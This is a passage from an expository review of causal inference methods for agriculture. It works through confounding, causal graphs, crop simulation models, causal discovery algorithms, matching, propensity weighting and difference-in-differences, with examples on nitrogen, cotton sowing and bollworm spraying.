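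The three sets of estimates agreed fairly well from place to place, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87, but their averages agreed less. The mean effect for the fertilized plots was 1.9 t/ha in the causal forest (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.1) and 1.5 and 1.3 t/ha in the boosted forests. A gap of about half a tonne per hectare is large where the national average yield is about 2.4 t/ha. Some of the gap may come from the pairing, which gives more weight to trials with many plots, and some from pooling trials with different shares of fertilized plots. Randomization within each trial does not remove differences between trials, as the American corn fields showed.

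In his more recent review of the analysis of on-farm experiments, Tanaka sees evidence that causal machine learning can improve estimates of treatment effects, but no algorithm that works best everywhere, according to Aarhus University's *When the field becomes the laboratory*. He recommends comparing the results of several methods and checking them against agronomic knowledge and farmers' experience.

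One alternative is to use a less flexible model. Duncan and Brorsen (2026), in *Spatial Spline for Variable Rate Nitrogen Using On-Farm Experiment Data*, report that the machine learning models currently used at the Data Intensive Farm Management project often overfit, or fit noise as if it were a pattern, and produce widely varying recommendations. Their model assumes that yield rises with nitrogen until it reaches a plateau. Only the height of the plateau varies, smoothly, across the field, and the analyst can incorporate results from past research. The fixed shape prevents the model from inferring an unusual response from a few odd cells, but also from detecting one that is real.

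In 1,000 simulated fields, varying the rate by this method recovered 67% of what a farmer loses by applying one uniform rate instead of the perfect rate at every spot. The gain was $1.47 per acre, or about $3.60 per hectare. Perfect knowledge of the field would therefore have added only about $5.40 per hectare over the best single rate, if "uniform application" in that study means a well-chosen rate. The $150 to $660 from the Japanese trial is not directly comparable, because crops and prices differ between the studies. But given Pannell's argument about flat payoffs, one would expect a figure closer to Duncan and Brorsen's, at least on farms whose usual rate is already near the optimum.

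## Representing cause and effect in crops, soils, weather and pests

A causal forest adjusts for the field characteristics the analyst supplies. Leaving out soil reversed the sign of the estimate in the two-soil district, and including the wrong variable can do the same. Analysts usually choose which variables to include with the help of a causal graph. Each arrow in the graph marks a possible direct effect of one variable on another, but not the effect's size or shape. The arrows never form a loop, so a pest population that influences its own later numbers appears once for each date. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it means that one variable has no direct effect on another.

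### The cotton bollworm and its causes

The cotton bollworm (*Helicoverpa armigera*) is a moth whose caterpillars feed on cotton and many other crops. In *Leveraging causality and explainability in digital agriculture*, Tsoumas, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues (2025) drew a causal graph of 16 variables with the number of bollworms as the outcome. They had 8,202 trap counts from Greek cotton-growing areas for 2019 to 2022, but they took its arrows from earlier research on the insect and from expert knowledge.

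| Variable | How it affects bollworm numbers |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Changes growth, egg production and survival; the insect completes its life cycle only between 17.5 and 32.5°C |
| Rain | Heavy rain lowers numbers; rain also raises soil water |
| Soil water and air humidity | Change how many moths emerge |
| Parasitism | Insects that attack bollworm eggs lower numbers, at a rate that depends on temperature and humidity |
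| Growth stage of the cotton | Females lay eggs on the fruiting parts; leaf cover changes how much spray reaches its target |
| Spraying | Lowers numbers if it works, which depends on growth stage and on the wind at the time |
| Southern Oscillation Index | This measure of the El Niño cycle goes with the size of the first spring generation, and so with the next |

The causal graph also includes wind, which carries moths in from elsewhere, as well as the cotton variety, the cropping system and the neighbouring crops. Tsoumas and colleagues plan to use the graph to decide which variables to adjust for when they estimate effects, and to choose inputs for forecasts that should stay accurate in new areas.

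The graph is weakest around spraying, the one variable the farmer controls during the season. The team describes arrows into spraying from growth stage and wind, both of which change how well a spray works. But farmers mostly spray because they have seen bollworms, and the team describes no arrow from earlier pest numbers to the decision to spray. Earlier numbers also affect later ones, so they are a confounder, and probably the most important one. In two of the four seasons, the team estimated that spraying increased the pest. The graph already includes the size of the previous generation, so adding one arrow from it to spraying might fix the problem.

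"Spraying" is also ambiguous. If it means the amount of insecticide that lands on the plants, wind is one of its causes. If it means the farmer's decision to spray, wind changes the effect of that decision. The graph should then have arrows from both wind and spraying to pest numbers, although arrows alone cannot show that one cause alters the effect of another.

### What to adjust for

Growth stage is a confounder in this graph, so an analyst should compare sprayed and unsprayed fields at the same growth stage. More generally, a set of measurements $Z$ is enough if it contains no effects of the action and blocks every path between action and outcome that starts with an arrow *into* the action. The effect of setting the action $T$ to a value $t$, written $do(T=t)$, then follows from

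$$\mathsf{E}[Y \mid do(T=t)] = \sum_z \mathsf{E}[Y \mid T=t, Z=z]\,P(Z=z).$$

This is the calculation from the two-soil district, where $Z$ was the soil and each soil counted by its share of the fields.

The condition about effects of the action is easy to break, because effects of the action are often the best predictors of the outcome. Suppose 10 kg of nitrogen per hectare raises mid-season greenness by 0.02 on NDVI, a satellite index of green vegetation, and each 0.01 of greenness adds 0.1 t/ha of grain. Those 10 kg therefore add 0.2 t/ha. If nitrogen raises yield only by growing canopy, greenness is a mediator and the graph is

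$$\text{nitrogen} \rightarrow \text{greenness} \rightarrow \text{yield}.$$

If nitrogen affects yield only through crop greenness, two equally green fields have the same expected yield, however much nitrogen each received. A regression of yield on nitrogen and greenness would therefore give nitrogen a coefficient of zero. Its forecasts would be excellent, but a farmer who stopped fertilizing because of that zero would lose all the yield that nitrogen adds.

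The result can be worse than zero. Good soil also makes a crop greener, and it may raise yield in other ways, for example by holding water for the weeks when the grain fills. In suitable units, let greenness be $G = N + S$ and yield be $Y = G + S$, where $N$ is nitrogen and $S$ is soil quality. One more unit of nitrogen raises yield by one unit. But since $S = G - N$, the same yields also satisfy

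$$Y = 2G - N,$$

so with greenness held fixed, nitrogen seems to *lower* yield by one unit. If two fields are equally green and one had more nitrogen, that one must have the poorer soil. Greenness is a common effect of nitrogen and soil here, and holding it fixed creates a link between them that did not exist before. Assigning the nitrogen by lottery would not help.

An analyst can make the same mistake just by selecting records. Suppose a lottery gives extra nitrogen to 50 good and 50 poor fields in the two-soil district, and a grain buyer keeps records only of fields that yielded more than 6 t/ha. The unfertilized poor fields, at 5 t/ha, drop out. The fertilized fields average 7.5 t/ha and the remaining unfertilized fields average 8.0 t/ha, so nitrogen appears to reduce yield by 0.5 t/ha, although it actually raises yield by 1.0 t/ha on average. The error arises because yield is a common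 effect of soil and nitrogen, and selecting records by yield conditions on it.

If farmers give more nitrogen to thin crops, greenness measured *before* fertilizing is a confounder, and the analysis should adjust for it. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Control Group Construction in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) shows that confounders can be hard to distinguish from mediators. In its fertilizer example, a field counts as treated if it received any fertilizer between September 2022 and 1 May 2023, and the adjustment variables cover the growing season up to the same day. A crop measurement from March would be a confounder for a field fertilized in April but a mediator for one fertilized in February. Analysts using satellite data often don't know when a field was fertilized, so they can't easily tell which it is.

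Some confounders have not been measured. For a study of advice on when to sow cotton, *Evaluating Digital Tools for Sustainable Agriculture using Causal Inference* (2022) includes the farmer's knowledge in the graph as a common cause of the various management practices. The study had no data on that knowledge or those practices, and treated the practices as constant because the directors of the farmers' cooperative saw no significant differences between fields. This assumption may be right, and the graph at least shows that the estimate depends on the directors' impression.

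### One day in a crop simulation model

Crop simulation models put equations behind the arrows. Well-known examples are APSIM, which Australian and international researchers developed together, DSSAT and WOFOST. They compute photosynthesis, development and the division of new growth among the parts of the plant, using weather, soil and management as inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgriPINN*, give the daily growth step of a similar model called LINTUL5:

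$$\Delta B = \text{RUE} \times \text{PAR} \times \left(1 - e^{-k\,\text{LAI}}\right) \times F.$$

$\Delta B$ is the dry matter the crop adds that day. PAR is the sunlight that plants can use, and LAI, the leaf area index, is the leaf area above each square metre of ground. The extinction coefficient $k$ describes how quickly light fades down through the leaves. RUE, the radiation-use efficiency, is the dry matter the crop makes from each megajoule it intercepts. The stress factor $F$, which runs from 0 to 1, represents water shortage in LINTUL5's equation, and models commonly treat nitrogen shortage in a similar way.

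If a crop has a leaf area index of 3 and an extinction coefficient of 0.5, a share $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, of the light reaches the ground. On a day with 10 MJ of usable light per square metre, the leaves therefore catch 7.8 MJ. At 3 g per megajoule, the crop grows by about 23 g/m². A nitrogen shortage with a stress factor of 0.7 reduces this to about 16 g/m². Enough nitrogen would therefore add 7 g/m² that day, or 70 kg of dry matter per hectare.

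The shortage also reduces later growth, because less growth today means fewer leaves tomorrow. If it had already limited the leaf area index to 2, the day's growth would be only 13 g/m². However, extra leaves add less growth as the canopy gets denser, because it already catches most of the light. Without stress, doubling the leaf area index from 1 to 2 raises growth by 61%, while doubling it from 3 to 6 raises growth by only 22%. This is one reason the yield response to nitrogen flattens.

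A user can simulate an intervention by running a crop model twice with the same soil and weather, changing only the nitrogen rate. The two runs give both potential outcomes for one field in one season, which no trial can observe together. Confounding doesn't arise in the runs because the user sets the rate, but calibrating the model's parameters to ordinary farm records can reintroduce it.

Calibration is a weak point of these models. Shi and colleagues note that they typically need extensive calibration, site-specific parameters and detailed management records. Few farms can measure radiation-use efficiency, and a biomass record alone does not determine it. For example, an efficiency of 3 with a stress factor of 0.7 gives the same growth as an efficiency of 2.1 with no stress, because the product is 2.1 in both cases. Models calibrated to these two pairs of values would fit the same biomass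 record equally well, but the first would predict that relieving the nitrogen shortage raises the day's growth from 16 to 23 g/m², while the second would predict no gain from adding nitrogen. A well-fertilized test strip in the same field would show which model was right.

### Thirteen models of the same maize

Crop modelers also choose different equations. In *Explaining climatic drivers of yield anomalies in global crop models*, Oberleitner, Baklanov and colleagues compared 13 models that simulated maize worldwide for 1971 to 2015 from the same climate data. They counted a year as a yield failure if the yield fell at least 15% below its trend. Failures made up from 3% to almost 50% of the results, depending on the model and the climate zone.

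Most of the models linked crop failure mainly to low rainfall, at least without irrigation, but one model, CYGMA1p74, had more failures in the tropics when the season was too wet. In every climate zone, about half of the models had failures when sunlight was strong, while the others had them when it was weak or showed no clear direction. Either link can make sense, because weak light limits photosynthesis and strong light dries out the crop in models that include radiation when they calculate water demand.

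A second set of runs intervened on the water supply by giving the maize enough irrigation. This almost eliminated drought, and too little light became the leading factor in tropical and temperate climates. In dry regions, some models then responded to heat, while others responded to cold or in no consistent direction.

The rankings are only indirect evidence about how the crop models work, because Oberleitner and colleagues trained a separate predictive model on each crop model's output and scored its inputs with SHAP, a feature attribution method. Sunlight, heat and rain tend to vary together, and the crop models also disagreed about when the maize matures, so some of the differences in the rankings may come from the weather in different growing seasons.

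Deliberately changing the inputs gives a cleaner comparison of models. In *Substantial Differences in Crop Yield Sensitivities Between Models*, Müller, Jägermeyr and colleagues traced how simulated yields responded to temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and nitrogen fertilizer. The full experiment required more than 700 global simulations per crop, according to Oberleitner and colleagues. It revealed large differences in these responses, even between models with the same or closely related cores. Such differences matter when choosing a fertilizer rate, because the choice depends on how yield responds to nitrogen.

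The models may also share the same errors. *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield losses from climatic extremes* (Auer, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on a comparison of 13 models with historical regional yields. One possible reason for the underestimate is that the models neglect combinations of stresses because scientists don't understand them well enough, according to earlier research cited in *A data-driven method for identifying climate drivers of agricultural yield failure* (Sweet, 2026). The 13 models also omit pests and diseases, and crop simulations usually omit weeds too. A cotton simulation without bollworms will overestimate the harvest in a bad bollworm year. It will also overestimate the return on fertilizer if bollworms eat some of the extra bolls that the fertilizer produces.

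### Learning the arrows from data

Causal discovery algorithms infer the arrows from data, which is attractive when experts are unsure of them. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a line between every pair of variables, then removes the line between any two that are statistically independent, or that become independent when some other variables are held fixed. Suppose rain and yield are correlated overall, but not among fields with equal soil moisture. The algorithm then removes the line between rain and yield, leaving rain – moisture – yield.

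The remaining lines still lack directions, and the data often cannot supply them. The pattern of independence would be the same whether rain affected moisture and moisture affected yield, or yield affected moisture and moisture affected rain. Basic knowledge of farming rules out the second, but the algorithm uses only the data. It can find directions when two variables have a common effect. Soil quality and a randomly assigned nitrogen rate are unrelated overall but become related among fields with equal yields, so both arrows must point at yield. *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets* describes how PC finds these patterns, known as colliders, and then directs other lines where it can without creating new colliders or loops. Any line that could still run either way stays undirected.

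PC works only if the data contain every common cause of the variables, the true graph has no loops and the independence tests are correct. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that one wrong test can affect the entire graph. PC also assumes faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so, not because effects happen to cancel. Good farming can violate this assumption. If farmers gave poor soil just enough extra nitrogen to match the yields of good soil, soil quality and yield would be unrelated in the records, and PC would delete the line between them even though soil has a large effect.

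FCI, a method related to PC, allows for hidden common causes. It puts a circle at the end of a line when the data don't determine the direction. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that FCI can sometimes detect an unobserved variable. According to *CauTion* (2026), it is as sensitive as PC to errors in the tests.

The assumption about hidden causes is easy to forget once an algorithm returns a plausible graph. *Interpretable rainfall modelling reveals rapid reorganisation of Amazonian rainfall under vegetation loss* (2026) used the PC algorithm to check whether vegetation affects rainfall through atmospheric processes. It supported that pathway and detected no additional confounders. The paper rightly notes that the method can find only confounders that are in the dataset and vary within it. The training period was a year and a half.

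### Rivers, wheat and time series

Weather stations, soil probes and satellites produce measurements over time, which help show which variable affects which, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Granger causality, the older method for such data, tests whether the past values of one variable improve the forecast of another. *Causal networks for climate model evaluation and constrained projections* explains that this method tends to miss real links when there are many variables or when each variable closely resembles its own recent past. The second condition holds for soil moisture.

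PCMCI, which Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, deals with this in two stages. The first uses a version of PC to find a short list of likely earlier causes for each variable. The second tests each link again while holding fixed the likely causes of both variables. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) states that a causal reading requires faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no effects within a single time step, and causal relationships that stay the same over time. A newer version, PCMCI+, allows effects within a time step, and another, LPCMCI, allows for hidden variables. The requirement that relationships stay the same is hard to meet for crops, because a dry week at flowering does far more harm than a dry week when the grain is ripe.

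Zaerpour, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Agriculture's impact on water–energy balance varies across climates*, applied PCMCI+ to data from 1980 to 2014 for 1,342 river catchments in the United States and Great Britain. The strength of the link from rainfall to streamflow, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.43 in the United States and 0.41 in Great Britain. In temperate areas, catchments with a larger share of cropland tended to have a weaker link (a rank correlation of −0.75), while in snowy areas they tended to have a stronger one (0.51). They conclude that agriculture weakens the dependence of rivers on rain in temperate climates and strengthens it in snowy ones.

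The first half of that analysis is causal discovery, but the second is an ordinary correlation between places. The study had no record of how cropland changed over time, so it could not include cropland in the time-series graph. Farmers tend to plough flat land with deep soil, which may release rain slowly even without crops. A random forest ranked cropland above vegetation and rainfall seasonality as a predictor of unusual water balances, but that ranking does not remove confounding by slope or soil.

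Learned arrows can be strange, as an example with wheat shows. *Hierarchical Causal Structure Learning* (Hermes, van Heerwaarden and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten variables from winter wheat plots in Switzerland over four years, with 305 to 634 plots a year. It used a method called CAM, which can direct every arrow because it assumes that effects are smooth and nonlinear and that the remaining noise follows a bell curve. The learned graph had two arrows pointing directly at yield, from the number of days until the ears appear and from the protein content of the grain.

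The first arrow is reasonable, since the heading date determines how long the crop has to build up reserves. The second, from grain protein to yield, is harder to accept. Other studies have also found that wheat with more protein yields less, and Hermes and colleagues suggest that the plant may allocate protein to its leaves instead of the grain. But a heavy crop also spreads its nitrogen over more starch, so the arrow would run from yield to protein. The wheat variety could also affect both protein and yield, and the method assumes no hidden common causes at the level of the plots. The fitted model can simulate interventions, but a simulated change in grain protein will mislead a breeder if the arrow points the wrong way.

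The team didn't try to learn how causes that vary from year to year, such as rainfall, affect one another, because four years were too few, however many plots each year contained. Its simulations had six arrows among eight observed variables. The learned graph needed about 2.9 corrections on average with 25 groups of 25 plots and 0.5 with 250 groups of 250, but few crop trials have 250 seasons.

Knowledge of mechanisms can help identify causes when data alone cannot. Suzuki, Yamamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series*, recommend using it to rule out causal arrows in advance. Sunlight, for example, affects the organisms in an ecosystem without being affected by them. *Understanding Corn Production Complexity* follows this approach with simulated maize and finds that genetics, environment and management affect yield through nitrogen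 uptake and transpiration. Because the maize was simulated, real fields may differ.

### Crop equations inside a neural network

Hybrid models combine a crop model with machine learning. The simplest kind feeds the crop model's output into a predictive model as extra inputs, and Shi and colleagues cite an example in which APSIM's output improved forecasts of maize yield. Their own model, AgriPINN, builds the growth equation into the training of a neural network. From weather, soil and management, the network estimates the crop's biomass $B$ along with the light, leaf area, efficiency and water stress behind it. Training minimizes

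$$\underbrace{\text{mean}\,(B - B_{\text{obs}})^2}_{\text{fit to the data}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\text{mean}\left(\Delta B - \text{RUE} \cdot \text{PAR} \cdot (1 - e^{-k\,\text{LAI}}) \cdot F\right)^2}_{\text{fit to the growth equation}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily a violation of the equation counts. Only biomass needs observations.

Shi and colleagues first trained AgriPINN on simulated wheat and maize for 397 German regions from 1951 to 2015. They then fine-tuned it on a three-year field experiment near Selhausen in western Germany, where plots were sheltered from rain, rainfed or irrigated. AgriPINN predicted biomass with a root mean squared error up to 43% lower than those of LINTUL5 and three purely data-driven networks, and ran eight times faster than LINTUL5.

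This result concerns prediction because, although the experiment did intervene on water, the evaluation scores predictions of the level of biomass and not of the *difference* between irrigated and sheltered plots. Shi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the growth equation makes the network's "what if" predictions credible. One of their arguments is that limits on the plausible values leave essentially one way to divide growth among its causes. But limits that allow an efficiency of both 2.1 and 3 also allow both explanations of the 16 g/m² above, with water in place of nitrogen. Irrigation would add 7 g/m² under one explanation and nothing under the other, and the growth equation holds exactly in both. They also report that the estimated leaf area, stress and other hidden quantities agree with independent observations, which is better evidence. A direct test would be to train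 the network without the irrigated plots, use it to predict how much biomass irrigation would add to the rainfed ones, and compare that prediction with the gain in the field.

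## Estimating the effects of farm practices without an experiment

A causal graph shows which variables to adjust for, and the analyst then adjusts for them using existing farm data, such as sowing dates, spray records, subsidy forms and satellite images. Field trials would be more reliable, but they are expensive and cover few places. Some would also be hard to run, since few farmers would agree to plant cotton on a day that looks bad for sowing.

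Giannarakis, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards assessing agricultural land suitability with causal machine learning*, set out three conditions for estimating an effect from such data. Two of them already applied in the two-soil district: overlap, meaning that some fields of each kind get the practice and others do not, and unconfoundedness, meaning that no hidden confounder remains. Overlap can be written as

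$$0 < e(x) < 1, \qquad e(x) = P(T = 1 \mid X = x).$$

The probability $e(x)$ is called the propensity score. The third condition, consistency, requires that the observed yield of a field that got the practice equals its potential yield under the practice as the analyst defined it. Giannarakis and colleagues add that unconfoundedness probably fails in any observational study, including theirs.

### Matching and weighting

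Matching compares each field that got the practice (a treated field) with a similar one that did not (a control). In the two-soil district, an analyst would compare each fertilized field with unfertilized fields on the same soil. This gives an effect of 1.3 t/ha on the fertilized fields. The district-wide average effect is smaller, at 1.0 t/ha, because farmers applied fertilizer mostly to the fields that respond to it.

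Matching gets harder as the number of characteristics grows, because hardly any two fields agree on twenty of them. Analysts can instead match on the propensity score alone. But Brignoli, de Mey and Gardebroek (2024), in *Everything under control*, point out that the theorem behind this method applies to the true score, which analysts have to estimate and can easily model in the wrong form. Coarsened exact matching divides each characteristic into a few bins, matches fields that fall in the same bin for every characteristic, and discards the rest.

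Propensity weighting keeps all the fields but counts some more heavily than others. Each treated field gets the weight $1/e(x)$ and each control gets $1/(1-e(x))$:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{T_i Y_i}{e(X_i)} - \frac{(1-T_i)\,Y_i}{1-e(X_i)}\right).$$

On good soil the chance of getting the extra nitrogen was 0.2, so each of the 20 fields that got it is counted five times to represent all 100. On poor soil the chance was 0.8, so each of the 80 fields that got it is counted 1.25 times, which also makes 100. The weighted mean yield with the extra nitrogen is therefore 7.5 t/ha. The same calculation for the fields without it gives 6.5 t/ha, and the difference of 1.0 t/ha is the true average effect.

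The weights become a problem when overlap is poor. If only one field in fifty of some kind gets the practice, that field counts fifty times, and a hailstorm on it can change the estimate for the whole region. If no field of that kind gets the practice, weighting can't estimate the effect on those fields.

In *Farmers agronomic management responses to extreme drought and rice yields in Bihar*, Mkondiwa, Kishore and colleagues (2025) asked 512 rice farmers in 11 districts of the Indian state whether the 2022 drought had affected them. In seven districts everyone said yes, and in two districts nobody did. Affected and unaffected farmers can be compared within the same district only in Buxar, where 22 of 87 farmers were affected, and East Champaran, where 50 of 56 were. The two districts where nobody reported being affected also have canal irrigation, so comparing them with the rest mixes the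 effect of the drought with that of the canals.

Mkondiwa and colleagues used a causal forest with many farm characteristics to find similar farms in different districts, and estimated that the drought reduced yield by 0.94 t/ha, or about 23%. Adding characteristics makes a hidden confounder less likely but worsens overlap, because fewer farms match on all of them. Their yield model also adjusts for the transplanting date, which the drought delayed. Late transplanting is therefore a mediator, and the estimate probably omits some of the yield lost to it.

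### Sowing cotton on the right day

*Evaluating Digital Agriculture Recommendations with Causal Inference* (Tsoumas, Giannarakis and colleagues, 2022) used matching, weighting and three other methods to evaluate a tool that rates days for sowing cotton. Cotton seedlings grow poorly in cold soil. The tool combined a detailed weather forecast for the next two days with a coarser one for the following week, and rated each day from 0 to 3. The top rating required, among other things, a mean soil temperature above 18°C for ten days and daily highs above 26°C for five days. In spring 2021, a farmers' cooperative in Orchomenos, Greece, published the ratings on its website as daily maps.

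Farmers sowed 51 of the 171 fields on days with the top rating, and these are the treated fields. The other 120 are the controls. The mean yield was 3,145 kg/ha. After adjusting for soil, seed variety, field shape, soil moisture and the weather on the day of sowing, the team estimated these gains:

| Method | Estimated gain (kg/ha) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 546 | 211 to 880 |
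| Propensity weighting | 471 | 138 to 816 |
| Matching | 448 | 186 to 760 |
| X-learner | 437 | 300 to 574 |
| T-learner | 372 | 215 to 528 |

The T-learner trains one yield model on the treated fields and another on the controls, then takes the difference between their predictions. The X-learner builds on this by modelling the differences between observed and predicted yields. The estimated gains are 12 to 17% of the mean yield, and all five intervals exclude zero, which supports a positive effect. The agreement between the methods is limited evidence, however, because they all adjust for the same variables, and a confounder missing from those variables would bias all five estimates.

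The most obvious possible confounder is the farmer. Someone who checks the soil temperature before sowing may also be more careful with irrigation and pests. The study's causal graph treats farming practices as constant across the cooperative, yet yields ranged from 1,250 to 6,960 kg/ha. Soil, seed and weather may explain much of that range, but it is wide enough that differences between farmers could also contribute substantially. The cooperative's members share machinery, which could reduce the confounding. If the sowing day depended mostly on whose turn it was to use the seed drill, sowing days would have been assigned almost at random. It would be worth asking the cooperative whether this was the case.

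Overlap between the treated and control fields is also weak. The team's propensity model had an AUC of 0.88, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen treated field a higher score than a randomly chosen control 88% of the time. That would be good for a forecast, but here it means that the two groups are easy to tell apart. In a randomized trial, the AUC would be about 0.5. Removing fields with scores below 0.2 or above 0.8 left 48 treated fields and only 37 controls. Cold days rarely get the top rating, and the score includes the weather on the sowing day, so this step probably removed many of the fields sown in the coldest weather, where better timing should matter most.

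A farmer who never opened the website but sowed on a warm day counts as treated, so the estimate measures the effect of sowing on a favourable day. A cooperative deciding whether to pay for the tool needs to know the benefit of the maps themselves, which depends on how many farmers changed their plans because of them. Suppose the farmers would have sown 40 of the 51 fields on a favourable day anyway. If the other 11 fields each gained 437 kg/ha, and all fields are treated as equal in size, the maps would have added an average of 28 kg/ha across all 171 fields.

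### What refutation tests can find

The true effect is unknown, so analysts often check an estimate by altering the data and estimating again. The cotton team ran four of these refutation tests. The placebo test shuffles the treatment labels at random, which should bring the estimate to about zero, and it did, with results between −26 and 51 kg/ha. The second test adds a random variable to the adjustment set, and the third removes a random part of the data. Neither change should affect the estimate much, and the estimates moved by at most 28 kg/ha.

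The worst estimate in the two-soil district would also have passed these three tests. An analyst without soil data estimates that nitrogen lowers yield by 0.5 t/ha, when it actually raises it. Shuffling the nitrogen labels makes good and poor soils about equally common in both groups, which removes the bias along with any real effect, so the estimate moves to about zero, as the test requires. Adding a column of random numbers or dropping a fifth of the fields leaves the estimate near −0.5, which also counts as a pass. The tests can catch programming errors and results that depend on a few odd fields, but they can't detect a hidden confounder.

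The fourth test is a sensitivity analysis, which asks how much a hidden confounder would have to do to change the conclusion. For a simple yes-or-no confounder that adds the same amount to every yield, the bias is

$$\text{bias} = (\text{share among treated} - \text{share among controls}) \times (\text{effect on yield}).$$

In the two-soil district, good soil made up 20% of the fertilized fields and 80% of the others. Without the extra dose, it yielded 3 t/ha more than the other soil, so the bias in the raw comparison is (0.2 − 0.8) × 3 = −1.8 t/ha. For the cotton, suppose skilled farmers get 1,000 kg/ha more than the rest and ran 70% of the treated fields and 30% of the controls. Skill alone would then produce an apparent gain of 400 kg/ha, about as much as the study found.

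Tsoumas and colleagues simulated confounders of many different strengths and averaged the resulting estimates. The averages were between 85 and 116 kg/ha for the three methods they tested this way. They include estimates made with some very strong confounders, so they are not corrected estimates. According to *Evaluating Digital Tools for Sustainable Agriculture using Causal Inference*, a shorter version of the study, the estimates stayed largely positive and close to the originals when the simulated confounder was moderate. The simulations cannot show whether the real confounding among the Greek farmers is moderate.

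The cooperative supplied 2020 yields for some of the fields. These could serve as a check, because they are not in the adjustment set and sowing in 2021 cannot have changed them. If the treated fields had already yielded more in 2020, after the same adjustments, the likely reason would be better land or better farmers. Unlike shuffling the labels, this comparison keeps the link between the farmer and the sowing day.

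### Would a better algorithm help?

Brignoli and colleagues compared estimators by testing them on an invented subsidy scheme whose effect they knew. They built the test from the 2020 accounts of 81,834 farms in the European Union's Farm Accountancy Data Network. They varied the difficulty in five ways: whether relationships were linear, how much the subsidised and unsubsidised farms overlapped, how large the effect was, whether the sample over-represented some farms, and whether some confounders were hidden. The estimators included propensity score matching, coarsened exact matching, the causal forest and BART, a Bayesian method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

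The causal forest recovered the effect most consistently and described well how the effect differed between types of farm. Poor overlap hurt only the methods based on propensity scores. So the choice of algorithm matters, especially when relationships are as complex as they are on farms.

However, algorithms that chose their own variables did not reliably choose the right controls, and they did not correct for hidden confounding. The simulation made hidden confounding fairly easy to correct, because each hidden confounder was a mixture of three recorded variables plus some noise, and the algorithms had access to those variables. A farmer's skill would be harder to account for, since it may not be reflected in the records at all. In one set of scenarios, BART did worse with a short list of relevant variables than with the full data. Brignoli and colleagues suggest that it dropped the one control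 that would have corrected the sample, because that control was the weakest predictor on the list. The lasso can drop a confounder in much the same way.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Some hidden confounders do not need measuring if they stay the same over time. Difference-in-differences compares the change on treated fields with the change on controls:

$$\hat\tau = \big(\bar Y_{\text{treated, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{treated, before}}\big) - \big(\bar Y_{\text{control, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{control, before}}\big).$$

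Suppose that no field in the two-soil district got the extra nitrogen last year and that the weather was the same in both years. The fields that got it this year yielded 5.6 t/ha last year and 6.9 this year, while the others yielded 7.4 in both years. The estimate is 1.3 t/ha, which is the correct effect on the fertilized fields, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing that there are two soils.

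The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the dose, yields in both groups would have changed by the same amount. A drought could violate this assumption. If it cut yields by 1.0 t/ha on poor soil and only 0.2 t/ha on good soil, the fertilized fields, which are mostly poor, would lose more than the others. The estimate would fall from 1.3 to 0.82 t/ha, even if the nitrogen worked as well as before. Researchers often check whether yields in the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, which helps, but the trends can still diverge in the year of treatment.

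### Sprays that seemed to add moths

In their 2025 work on the cotton bollworm, Tsoumas and colleagues used this method to estimate what spraying did to the number of moths in pheromone traps across Greece. For each trap $i$ and week $t$ they fitted

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_{it} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the accumulated catch and $D_{it}$ marks the sprayed plots from the treatment onwards. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything constant about a plot, $\gamma_t$ absorbs whatever affects all plots in the same week, and $\beta_1$ is the estimated effect of spraying on the sprayed plots.

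| Year | Traps | Sprayed fields | Estimated effect on accumulated catch | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 82 | 18 | +35.6 | 30.6 to 40.6 |
| 2020 | 81 | 7 | +37.0 | 29.8 to 44.2 |
| 2021 | 109 | 12 | −13.9 | −20.8 to −6.9 |
| 2022 | 126 | 23 | −8.6 | −13.5 to −3.6 |

Spraying appeared to increase the number of moths per trap by about 36 in two seasons and reduce it by about 11 in the other two. All four results are statistically significant, but the 2020 result is based on seven sprayed fields, a count calculated from the percentages the team reports.

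The team's first explanation is that farmers spray infested plots, where the pest was already multiplying faster than on the comparison plots. The term $\alpha_i$ removes a constant gap between two plots but not a growing one. Using the *accumulated* catch makes this problem worse. For example, suppose an infested plot catches 10 moths a week and a comparison plot catches 4. After four weeks the farmer sprays the infested plot, which halves its catch to 5 a week for the next four weeks. The mean accumulated catch on the sprayed plot still rises from 25 before spraying to 52.5 afterwards, while on the comparison plot it rises from 10 to 26. The estimated effect is therefore +11.5 moths, although the true effect is −12.5.

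With weekly catches, the same example gives the right answer, a fall of 5 moths a week. The estimate can still be wrong if farmers spray just as an outbreak begins. If the catch would have risen from 10 to 20 without the spray but rose only to 12 with it, the estimated effect would be +2 instead of the true −8.

The team also suggests that the sprays were badly timed. A spray at the wrong moment may do nothing, which would explain an estimate near zero. Bad timing alone would not explain 36 additional moths, unless the insecticide also killed the insects that attack bollworm eggs. The team therefore combines the two explanations, that the sprays failed and that moth numbers were already rising faster on the plots that received them.

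Some control plots may also have had unreported sprays. The data came from Corteva, a company that sells pesticides, and farmers may not have told it about cheaper products from competitors or about sprays that broke the rules of an environmental scheme. Unreported sprays would make the estimated reduction smaller but should not reverse it. If sprays work equally well everywhere and a third of the control plots were sprayed, the comparison would show roughly two thirds of the true reduction.

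Infestation therefore accounts for most of the result in 2019 and 2020, and there is no reason to think it stopped applying in 2021. The two negative estimates come from the same equation and the same kind of data, so matching the expected effect of an insecticide is not enough reason to accept them. If infested plots biased them upwards too, the true reductions were larger.

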